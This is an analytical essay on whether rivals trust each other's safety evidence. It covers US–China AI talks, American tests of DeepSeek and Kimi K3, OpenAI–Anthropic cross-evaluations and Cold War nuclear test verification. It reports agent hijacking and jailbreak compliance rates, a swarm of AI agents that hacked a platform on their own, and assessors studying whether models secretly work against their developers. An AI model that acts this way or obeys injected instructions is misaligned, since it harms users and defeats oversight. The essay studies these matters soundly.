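| Agenda for November | Testing advanced models before release, and keeping humans in command of the technology | The risks and benefits of AI |
| Shenzhen, November 19 | The leaders agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved | Xi called for more communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control |

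*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention military operations and that neither side has explained how the military understanding will work. The troop talks in Vienna stalled partly because the alliances had never agreed on whom to count. Washington and Beijing could have a similar problem if they disagree about what each has promised.

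Bessent had also said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing models before release. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks afterward mentions such an exchange. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What each side says about the other's good faith

On September 8, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and the agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the accusation "groundless" (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

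China would presumably have denied the accusation no matter who made it, so its denial shows little about how it treats American evidence. It is also hard for outsiders to check the accusation, because most of the evidence would be in the American companies' own records of who used their models.

Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He wrote that a worldwide slowdown would require cooperation with China, but also that the United States should hold China back, partly by keeping its limits on chip sales. China's foreign ministry answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", as ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports.

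The chip limits would hurt China whoever proposed them, so bias isn't needed to explain the Chinese objection to them. The charge of "fearmongering" is different because it implies that Amodei overstated the danger for advantage, and it could serve as a reason to ignore his safety argument without examining it. A neutral author who made only that argument would probably have received a milder response. Xi himself said in Shenzhen that AI must remain under human control.

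Some American arguments for talking to China also give Beijing a reason to be guarded. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, said the United States learns about China's AI successes and failures from the dialogue. Without it, she said, Americans would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chow quoted her in a Hong Kong newspaper that Chinese officials can easily read, and an official who read her remarks could reasonably disclose less about a failed safety test.

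Both sides have also spoken more warmly about the dialogue. The Chinese government called it an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), and Bessent said it was meant to prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. But in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted those curbs among the main tests of the new goodwill. A Chinese official may find it hard to take American safety concerns at face value when the US government is also trying to slow China's AI industry.

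### American tests of Chinese models

The US government has published detailed safety evidence about Chinese AI. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, evaluated three DeepSeek models. According to GovConExec, it compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in subjects from software engineering to cybersecurity. The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best.

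BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that, in security tests, a DeepSeek model was 12 times more likely than the American models to be hijacked. In hijacking, an attacker slips malicious instructions to an AI agent while it is doing something else. The hijacked agents simulated phishing and data theft. In a test of jailbreaking, or wording a request to get around a model's safety training, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

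A Chinese reader could object to the source, the method, the lack of access or the motive, and these objections differ in strength.

Lack of access is the weakest reason to doubt CAISI's 94% figure. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models. If CAISI had invented the figure, DeepSeek could have run similar requests itself and published the result. Such easy checking makes a false result less likely to appear. By Bayes' rule, then, even a reader who thinks CAISI would have been pleased to publish the figure whether or not it was true has reason to discount it only slightly.

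The choice of measures deserves more suspicion. CAISI tested how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, and DeepSeek's did so four times as often as the American models. An institute in a neutral country might have tested for the American government's narratives as well. CAISI's test shows that DeepSeek's models lean toward Beijing, which few people doubted, but not whether the American models lean toward Washington.

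CAISI's finding on cost also depends on what it chose to compare. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, listed cost among the areas in which DeepSeek lagged. CAISI had found that one American model was 35% cheaper on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. But a 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found Chinese systems selling for as little as one-seventeenth of the price of comparable American ones. Both findings may be true, because the reports covered different models and a model with a low price per word can need more words to finish a task. A reader who saw only the NIST headline would still get a misleading idea of why so many customers were choosing Chinese models.

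Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the motive fairly clear when he said the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", a conclusion about all foreign AI drawn from tests of one company. His department also oversees export controls and gains if customers buy American. These interests are a good reason to distrust how the department selected and headlined the results, but a poor reason to distrust the jailbreaking figure, which DeepSeek's engineers could use to improve their model.

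CAISI also seems not to have persuaded some of its American audience. ABC News reports that Chinese models have since become more popular with American companies, although price may have mattered more to them than security.

### A low score that could be good or bad news

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly published a later test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One benchmark measured whether a model can build a complete attack from a software flaw it is given. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

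A British co-author makes an invented result less likely, because two agencies would have to agree to it. It does less to answer a charge of bias, since Britain is an American ally. Moonshot could try to reproduce its own score, but nobody outside could check the 76.2% because the testers did not name the American models. A neutral institute that left out the names would deserve the same criticism.

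A Chinese official could cite Kimi K3's low score on this test as proof that the model is less dangerous than its American rivals, or resent the score as a claim that Chinese engineers are behind. American officials have a similar choice. The score supports Bessent's claim that the United States leads, but it fits less well with his November warning about "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. The score and the warning are compatible, since a weaker model can do more harm if it is cheap and attackers can run it without the developer's safeguards. Officials who believe the score but cite it only when discussing competition would be using it selectively.

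Shen reported the result in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper owned by Alibaba, one of the companies that the American agencies later accused of distillation. The headline repeated the testers' finding that Kimi K3 was well behind. This is a small counterexample to the idea that Chinese readers encounter American findings only as propaganda, although the newspaper publishes in English for an international audience.

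### One report, believed and disbelieved

The magazine Beijing Cultural Review translated the CNAS report into Chinese, and the business and technology site Huxiu republished the translation as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). The headline describes the report as a rare admission by American hawks of losing ground on two fronts.

The magazine's preface attacks the report's motive, saying that it starts from American interests, uses its list of security threats to lobby the government to suppress China, and does not represent objective facts. The preface does not dispute any of the report's measurements, and the summary above it repeats several without objection, including one that puts leading Chinese models within 5 to 10 percentage points of two American models on a programming benchmark.

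Chinese readers were therefore invited to believe the parts that flatter China and distrust the parts that accuse it. This looks like the pattern Thaler found among American partisans, who trusted a message more when it suited them. A hawkish think tank that wants tougher policy benefits from showing that China is catching up fast, so the headline is wrong to present the praise as an admission against interest, which would deserve nearly full weight. Because the accusations serve the same purpose, a reader who discounts them for motive should discount the praise too.

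The same summary includes a safety finding that deserved a better reception. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 38.6% on a test of practical virology, while people averaged 22.6%. A model that can help with virus experiments may also help someone who wants to cause an outbreak, in China as much as anywhere else. Of all the exchanges here, this is the closest to an excess discount, because the preface's complaint about motive does not weaken the result, and a neutral author reporting the same score would not have faced that complaint.

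Even so, the evidence for bias is incomplete. A Chinese magazine that publishes an American attack on Chinese industry may need to include a warning in a preface, whether or not its editors believe the warning. The editors also thought the report worth translating, which made its figures available to Chinese readers who could disregard the preface.

### What Chinese testers cannot check

American testers could run DeepSeek's models themselves, so they did not have to trust the company's own account of its safety. No American official in these exchanges had to decide whether to trust a Chinese laboratory's safety report. Such a decision would directly test whether Americans discount Chinese safety evidence.

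Chinese testers are in a weaker position. Most leading American models are closed (their developers keep the weights secret), and Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their services in China. When an American company reports that its newest model passed a safety test, Chinese evaluators usually cannot repeat the test. In the earlier worked example, a 50% chance that the source would report a pass regardless lowered a reader's confidence by 21 points. China would therefore be justified in discounting American safety claims more than the United States discounts claims about downloadable Chinese models, even if both sides were equally honest and fair-minded.

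Chinese officials do seem to have believed one piece of American evidence. Chow reports that concern about AI risks rose at high levels in both countries after Anthropic released its Mythos model in April, revealing unprecedented abilities to carry out cyberattacks.

This fits the argument that people should discount reports of danger less than reports of safety, but it doesn't require trust in Anthropic. A Chinese official who thinks the worst of the United States has good reason to worry that an American company has built a powerful hacking tool. The same official might well ignore Anthropic's assurance that its safeguards prevent misuse. If so, Chinese officials will readily accept alarming American evidence but not reassuring evidence, and an exchange of truthful reports could leave both governments more frightened.

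### Reports by experts from both countries

If the United States and China discount evidence because of who wrote it, experts from both countries could write reports together. The International AI Safety Report, a review of research on the risks of advanced AI, comes closest to this. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and governments including the United States and China named experts to advise on the first edition, published in January 2025. The writers had the final say over the text, so neither government could dictate its findings.

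China also supported the second edition, in February 2026, but the United States did not. Nothing suggests that this was because Chinese experts took part, since they had also taken part in the first edition. The change more likely reflects the Trump administration's general dislike of international bodies and AI regulation.

A United Nations vote in the same month supports that explanation. The General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a 40-member scientific panel on AI that includes experts from both countries. The United States voted against the panel and called it an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel had not yet published any findings, so the Americans were objecting to the neutral author itself. Moving a report to an international body may therefore replace the rival's name with another that one side distrusts.

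These reports also require much less trust than a safety exchange would. The International AI Safety Report summarizes research that is mostly public already, and a Chinese expert who signs it does not vouch for any particular Chinese model. Agreement on the general risks gives negotiators shared terms and a common list of dangers, but it cannot show that two governments would accept each other's test results on a particular system.

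### What would an alert be worth?

The incident channel may soon carry alerts that each government must decide whether to believe. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, whom Lim and Kok interviewed, thinks the channel could work because it rests on shared vulnerabilities and does not require mutual trust first. He is probably right that the governments can set it up without trust, but trust will matter once one of them sends an alert.

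In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, acting on their own, hacked Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Suppose a similar swarm broke into a Chinese bank, and Washington alerted Beijing that the agents were American but that nobody had ordered the attack. Beijing should give the first claim nearly full weight, because it is an admission against interest. The second claim by itself should hardly change a Chinese official's mind, because the United States would say the same thing if it had ordered the attack. OpenAI's records would contain better evidence, but the official could not inspect them.

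Christopher LaRoche warns in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that a technical event could be misread as an attack because the United States and China have no shared criteria for sending alerts or common plan for responding, according to EconoTimes. Shared criteria would also help a government show that it had not ordered an attack. If both sides had already agreed on which records to send within hours of an incident, a government that had ordered one would have to forge the records quickly or visibly fail to send them. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that would not reveal sensitive details.

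China had to judge a claim of this kind from the United States after American planes bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts by telephone. The United States later said that faulty maps had led its planners to target the wrong building, but China rejected this explanation.

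## Do rival AI labs accept each other's safety results?

OpenAI and Anthropic have done something that Washington and Beijing have not. Each has run its own safety tests on the other's models, and each has had to respond to what a rival found. Their rivalry is partly personal. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic after arguing that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was commercializing AI too fast, as Ough (2026) recounts in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*

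### What the labs found in 2025

In June and July 2025, each company ran its internal tests on the other's released models. Both loosened some safeguards outside the models because they would have interfered with the tests.

OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. The Claude models were the best at following a developer's standing instructions when a user tried to persuade them to ignore those instructions, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On hard factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up.

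According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4 on most measures. But OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did worse than comparable Claude models, mainly because they were more willing to help with misuse. One example in Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) is detailed instructions for making drugs. Neither company found a seriously misaligned model.

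Both companies therefore published some results that favored a competitor, and these results are quite credible. A developer testing its own model gains by reporting a pass whatever the test showed, while a competitor gains by reporting a failure. In the terms of the earlier worked example, a competitor may invent failures but not passes, so only the failures it reports should count for less.

That reasoning fails if the two testers go easy on each other. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, warns that two dominant labs certifying each other could keep smaller competitors out without making AI much safer. The 2025 reports contain enough criticism that the labs probably hadn't agreed to go easy on each other, at least that time.

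OpenAI warned readers against exact comparisons, since each company knew its own models better and had different access to the other's. For example, one test of Claude reused prompts that OpenAI's testers had found by attacking particular OpenAI models. Claude's high score was partly to be expected, because nobody had searched for Claude's weak points. OpenAI pointed this out but still accepted that Claude was strong in this area, which other tests had also suggested. In one jailbreaking test, Claude did about as well as o3 once OpenAI accounted for mistakes by its automatic grader. A company biased against its rival would have had little reason to look for those mistakes.

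OpenAI was just as accepting of Anthropic's findings. It called Anthropic's good marks for o3 "external validation" of its own results, and wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic had identified broadly matched its existing research priorities. But OpenAI had little to lose by agreeing. It had launched a newer model, GPT-5, in early August, before the two reports came out on August 27, so it could present most of the criticism as already being addressed. Nobody knows whether it would have been as accepting if Anthropic had found a dangerous flaw in a model due for release the next week.

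Shortly after the tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its models in a dispute over terms of use. According to Techzine, both companies said the withdrawal was unrelated to the tests.

### The deal that nearly followed

The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September 2026 that the two companies had later discussed doing it again under contract. According to Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that story, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year. Each company would have searched the other's commercial models for weaknesses and dangers through the API that customers use. The agreement left out unreleased models, and both sides guaranteed not to keep the other's data.

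The talks reached the contract stage, but the companies then dropped the deal "for unknown reasons", according to a podcast's summary of the reporting that Ehsan quotes. Ehsan, who writes for an investment site, infers three possible reasons. A tester learns where its rival's model fails. It also collects answers that it could use to train its own model (distillation). And if a company releases a model after a rival has warned it in writing, the warning is evidence for anyone who later sues. Elon Musk, who runs the competing lab SpaceXAI, said that the liability in such a case "would be enormous".

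The terms of the deal weaken the first two explanations, because the tests covered only models already on sale and neither side could keep the data. However, a company can't easily check that its rival has deleted data. Liability looks more plausible, but in 2025 both companies had published criticisms of each other's models, and a plaintiff could use those too. The lawyers may also have disagreed about something else.

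There is no sign that either company lost interest because the offer came from the other, and rivals publicly welcomed another proposal that autumn. In his September essay calling for slower AI development, Amodei also promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favorably on the day the essay appeared. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (Claims Journal, 2026). Public support commits a company to little, though, and Ough suggests that Amodei's plan could also help keep legislators from intervening.

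### Who decides what outside evaluators publish?

An outside evaluator could, in principle, give rival labs a report written by neither the developer nor its competitor. Amodei said evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman then promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

Both promises left room for redaction. Amodei reserved the right to remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not findings that were merely unfavorable. Lilian Edwards, a law professor quoted by Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, worries that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks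 with the staff will find it hard to criticize them.

The labs took a tougher position in negotiations than in their promises. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both labs had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The labs feared that evaluators working on their premises would carry secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Another person told Reuters that the details a lab wants to keep secret can be the ones readers need to judge a model's risk.

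*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control until at least October 5, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports. Yet in its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required "review and approval" of the post.

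On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms below come from passages of the announcement quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and from the accounts of two of the assessors, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

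| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some. |
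| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | It sets its own priorities within the agreed access. |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's internal alignment tests are | Six weeks, without payment. It cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. |

Critics said this fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety staff OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI answered that no standards for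 such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thinks that the arrangement falls short of the pledge and that OpenAI chose good assessors when nobody was forcing it to. Both judgments seem about right.

A rival lab could still learn a lot from these reports, because the terms let Apollo and Transluce show where information is missing, though not the information itself. Apollo may say publicly how redactions affected its conclusions, and may report when OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said. Transluce will list the access it asked for and did not get, and will send an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

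The assessors' incentives differ too. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion. Anthropic would have good reason to give a favorable report by Goodfire less weight than one by an assessor with no such tie.

People can also distrust evaluators because of who they are. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members have long warned about AI. Third-party testing can therefore run into the same trouble as the UN's scientific panel on AI.

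### Would friendly firms hesitate too?

One way to test the reactive devaluation explanation is to ask which of the labs' difficulties would remain if the two companies liked and trusted each other.

Trade secrets would still matter. Any company that shows outsiders its unreleased work worries about leaks, even from friendly outsiders, because people change jobs. It worries much more when the outsiders sell a competing product, and distillation is a serious threat only from someone who wants to build one.

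Judges are suspicious of cooperation between competitors, so friendly rivals should worry about competition law more than hostile ones. In September 2026 four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down AI development. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) reports that the complaint cites Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The suit doesn't challenge labs testing each other's models or a company slowing down by itself, but it gives company lawyers a reason to be nervous about any joint safety work. Claims Journal reports that a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let labs share information about certain dangers, including loss of control over AI systems.

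The company would face liability whoever did the testing, because a written warning from a friend or from METR is as good evidence in court of what the company knew as a warning from a rival.

Only a competitor gains customers when a test makes a model look bad. The 2025 results soon reached potential buyers, because VentureBeat turned them into advice for businesses on what to test before adopting GPT-5. A lab that doubts a rival's unflattering test for this reason is justified. The closest thing to reactive devaluation in the record is probably Altman's "fear-based marketing" remark about Mythos, which was partly fair because the warning about the model also advertised it.

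Unlike the other accounts, reactive devaluation would explain why a lab rejected a rival's finding after accepting the same finding from a neutral tester. Nobody has reported such a case. The labs' behavior mostly suggests that they believe each other's results well enough but are reluctant to let each other produce more.

They also share data when they have a common enemy. Since at least April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have exchanged information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, on attempts by Chinese competitors to copy their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). As with flaws in shared software, none of the three would gain much by misleading the others.

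### How far does the comparison with states go?

Rival labs have advantages that rival states lack. People move between labs and bring their methods with them, and OpenAI needed only minimal changes to run its internal tests on Claude. Labs also share courts, so if Anthropic had kept OpenAI's data after signing the 2026 agreement, OpenAI could have sued. A state that catches its rival breaking a promise usually has to retaliate or put up with it. States also have more reason to be careful, because believing a false report could threaten their security, while a lab would probably lose money or reputation.

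The labs' biggest advantage over governments is that they can check each other's results. Anthropic staff who doubted OpenAI's scores for Claude could have run similar tests themselves, and OpenAI could do the same with Anthropic's findings about its models. Governments can do this only with models whose weights are public, as in the American tests of DeepSeek.

Rival labs can't run their own tests on models that a company uses only internally. Transluce will have access to at least one such model at OpenAI but may not publish any results about it. Anthropic will have to judge OpenAI's assurances about that model much as a Chinese evaluator judges American assurances.

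## How did nuclear rivals come to accept each other's test data?

Cold War governments could not rerun each other's nuclear tests the way AI labs can rerun a rival's tests on any model that is on sale. American scientists had to estimate the size of a Soviet test from tremors recorded far outside the Soviet Union, and Washington and Moscow argued over those estimates from 1976 until 1990.

The argument was about the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974. It limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) explain in *The Politics of Verification* that the limit had little to do with what seismologists could measure. The head of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but the defense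 secretary insisted on at least 150.

Both countries said they observed the limit from 1976, but the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. Each side had promised to hand over the true yields of two tests from each distinct testing area only once the treaty was ratified. The two sides did not exchange these figures until June 1988, so for twelve years the Americans lacked the data that would have helped most.

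### From tremor to yield

An underground explosion sends P waves, which resemble sound waves, through the Earth. Seismologists measure the height of these waves at many stations, correct for distance and average the results to get a magnitude. The scale is logarithmic, so each extra unit means ground motion ten times as large.

To turn a magnitude into a yield, they need past explosions of known size. The United States used its own tests in Nevada and some French tests in the Sahara. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the resulting formula for large explosions in Nevada:

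log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95

The largest Soviet tests of the late 1970s had magnitudes of about 6.2. Multiplying by 1.25 gives 7.75, and subtracting 4.95 leaves 2.80. Ten to the power of 2.80 is 631 kilotons, more than four times the limit.

The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy in P waves, while the rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is cold and solid and transmits them well. The same bomb therefore produces a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan. To allow for this, seismologists subtract a correction from the Soviet magnitude before converting it to a yield, and the estimate depends heavily on the size of the correction.

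| Correction | Magnitude after correction | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 631 kilotons |
| 0.2, the official American figure from 1977 | 6.0 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 5.85 | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45, Evernden and Marsh's figure for Semipalatinsk | 5.75 | 173 kilotons |

Americans had good evidence for a large correction without Soviet help. In 1965 they had exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska, where the rock also transmits P waves well, and the Nevada formula overestimated its yield at 300 kilotons. They could also measure surface waves, which mostly avoid the deep hot rock. For 33 Soviet tests, uncorrected yield estimates from P waves were three to four times as large as those from surface waves. With a correction of 0.45, the two methods agreed for the Semipalatinsk tests.

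The figure in the last row of the table is still above 150 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh thought that local rock or small errors in the formula could explain the excess. Another team, led by Lynn Sykes, combined data from both kinds of wave and got an average of 150 kilotons for the six largest tests at the site between 1976 and 1986. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment published those figures in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988).

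### "Likely" violations

Soon after April 1976, the Air Force office that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet tests far above the limit. The Carter administration complained privately, and Moscow rejected the complaint. In 1977 the office's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates should be corrected downward, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests.

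That caution made sense for a military planner who wanted to know the worst case, but it was a poor basis for accusing anyone. If the true correction was 0.45, analysts would have estimated a legal test of 150 kilotons at about 308. From 1981 the US government nevertheless repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. President Reagan made the charge in a report to Congress in December 1985 and again in *National Security Decision Directive 260* (Office of the Historian).

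Some critics distrusted the correction. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that Carter's officials had introduced it to avoid confronting Moscow, and had made tests of around 300 kilotons look legal. The suspicion was understandable, since Carter wanted a wider test ban and the correction helped Moscow. But the Alaskan explosion had shown the error it corrected twelve years earlier.

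Even a perfect correction leaves random error. The US government described its estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of the readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, so some legal tests would appear to be illegal. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimated yields above the limit, depending on the correction used. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, roughly the same number were above the limit, but the US government accused only the Soviet Union of violations.

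A country that cheated could not control whether the error made a test look smaller or larger, though officials also treated the error as room for cheating. Even if the estimates were that rough, a 200-kiloton test would appear to be 150 kilotons or less only about one time in five, and three such tests in a row would all appear that small less than once in a hundred.

In June 1988 William Burns, the director of the arms control agency, told Congress that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and gave this as the reason for saying a violation was likely. This reasoning violates Bayes' rule, because American instruments would have been just as imprecise if the Soviet Union had complied.

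Burns did not speak for the whole government. Gordon (1986) reported in the New York Times that the CIA had concluded that earlier estimates were too high and had adopted a new method. A year later six agencies voted on whether the Soviets had probably broken the treaty. The State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA said no, while the arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the defense secretary's office said yes. Reagan broke the tie in favor of a "likely" violation. This account comes from *Presidential Report to the Congress* by Hafemeister, who was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing that year.

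### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

The obvious remedy was to put instruments near the Soviet site. In 1979 the United States offered to set up a seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk, and the Soviets accepted a few months later. Washington then decided it could not supply the equipment, because it had tightened controls on technology exports after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

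Private scientists accepted each other's test data before their governments did. On May 28, 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three American monitoring stations around the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. A team from the University of California, San Diego installed the first instruments that July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). Soviet scientists planned to set up equipment in Nevada in return, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*. The two groups also planned what NRDC described as the first computer network to link several facilities in both countries.

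The stations had no Soviet nuclear tests to record at first, because Gorbachev suspended testing from August 1985 until February 1987. The scientists could still study how the local rock carried seismic waves by recording chemical explosions of known size that Soviet teams set off near the test site. A station 255 kilometers away clearly picked up one equivalent to just ten tons of TNT.

The American government was less eager. In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install twelve stations in the Soviet Union. Moscow seemed willing, but the White House rejected the plan. A year later the administration told a House committee that comparing readings taken in the Soviet Union with its preferred method "would serve no practical purpose". At the same hearing, it complained that there was too little data to support the seismologists' claims.

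In a Russian history of the project, Amramina and Pilipenko conclude that private organizations can achieve things that politicians cannot. The project showed that Moscow would let foreigners run instruments next to one of its most secret sites. But it did not give the two governments a shared measurement of a nuclear test, and Reagan's officials wanted such a measurement made with a different instrument.

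### Measuring each other's bombs

That instrument was CORRTEX, a cable that engineers lower into a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes and shortens the cable. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so engineers can estimate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. They need to know the cable's exact distance from the bomb, because an error of one meter can change an estimate near 150 kilotons by about 50 kilotons.

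In 1987, specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats, and the two sides decided to compare their measurement methods on real explosions (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Joint Verification Experiment*). Soviet scientists came to Nevada for an American test on August 17, 1988 (White House announcement, Reagan Library 1988), and Americans measured a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk on September 14.

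A joint measurement let the Americans check the yield of a Soviet test, which an exchange of figures did not. If the Soviets had cheated by declaring a 200-kiloton calibration test as 100, American analysts who trusted the figure would have halved their estimate of every other Soviet test of similar size. The treaty's original terms gave them no way to check a declared yield, so many experts doubted that the figures would be much use. At Semipalatinsk, the Americans could measure the yield with their own cable, compare it with the seismic magnitude and work out the correction for that site.

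In the Nevada test, CORRTEX measured a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, according to the Washington Post. Under the headline "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'", the Soviet news agency TASS reported that Moscow's distant seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. American officials had called that kind of instrument unreliable.

The chief American negotiator, Paul Robinson, said the test was clearly below the threshold. He was probably right, since CORRTEX could be off by 30% and American scientists could check the yield by radiochemical analysis, which is accurate to about 10%. But he was allowing for measurement error in an American test, which his government had refused to do for Soviet tests for most of the decade.

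Soviet figures matched records that Moscow did not control. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. For four of them, a seismic station in Norway had recorded a type of wave that travels through the Earth's crust, and all four measurements agreed with the published yields to within 30%. This showed that the Soviet figures were consistent with one another, but Moscow could still have understated them all by the same proportion, which is why the jointly measured explosion mattered.

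### How much did the measurements change?

In February 1990, President George H. W. Bush's first report on Soviet compliance dropped the charge of "likely" violations and said only that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit. Hafemeister thinks the larger correction should have been enough, but writes that "it took CORRTEX measurements to make the political shift".

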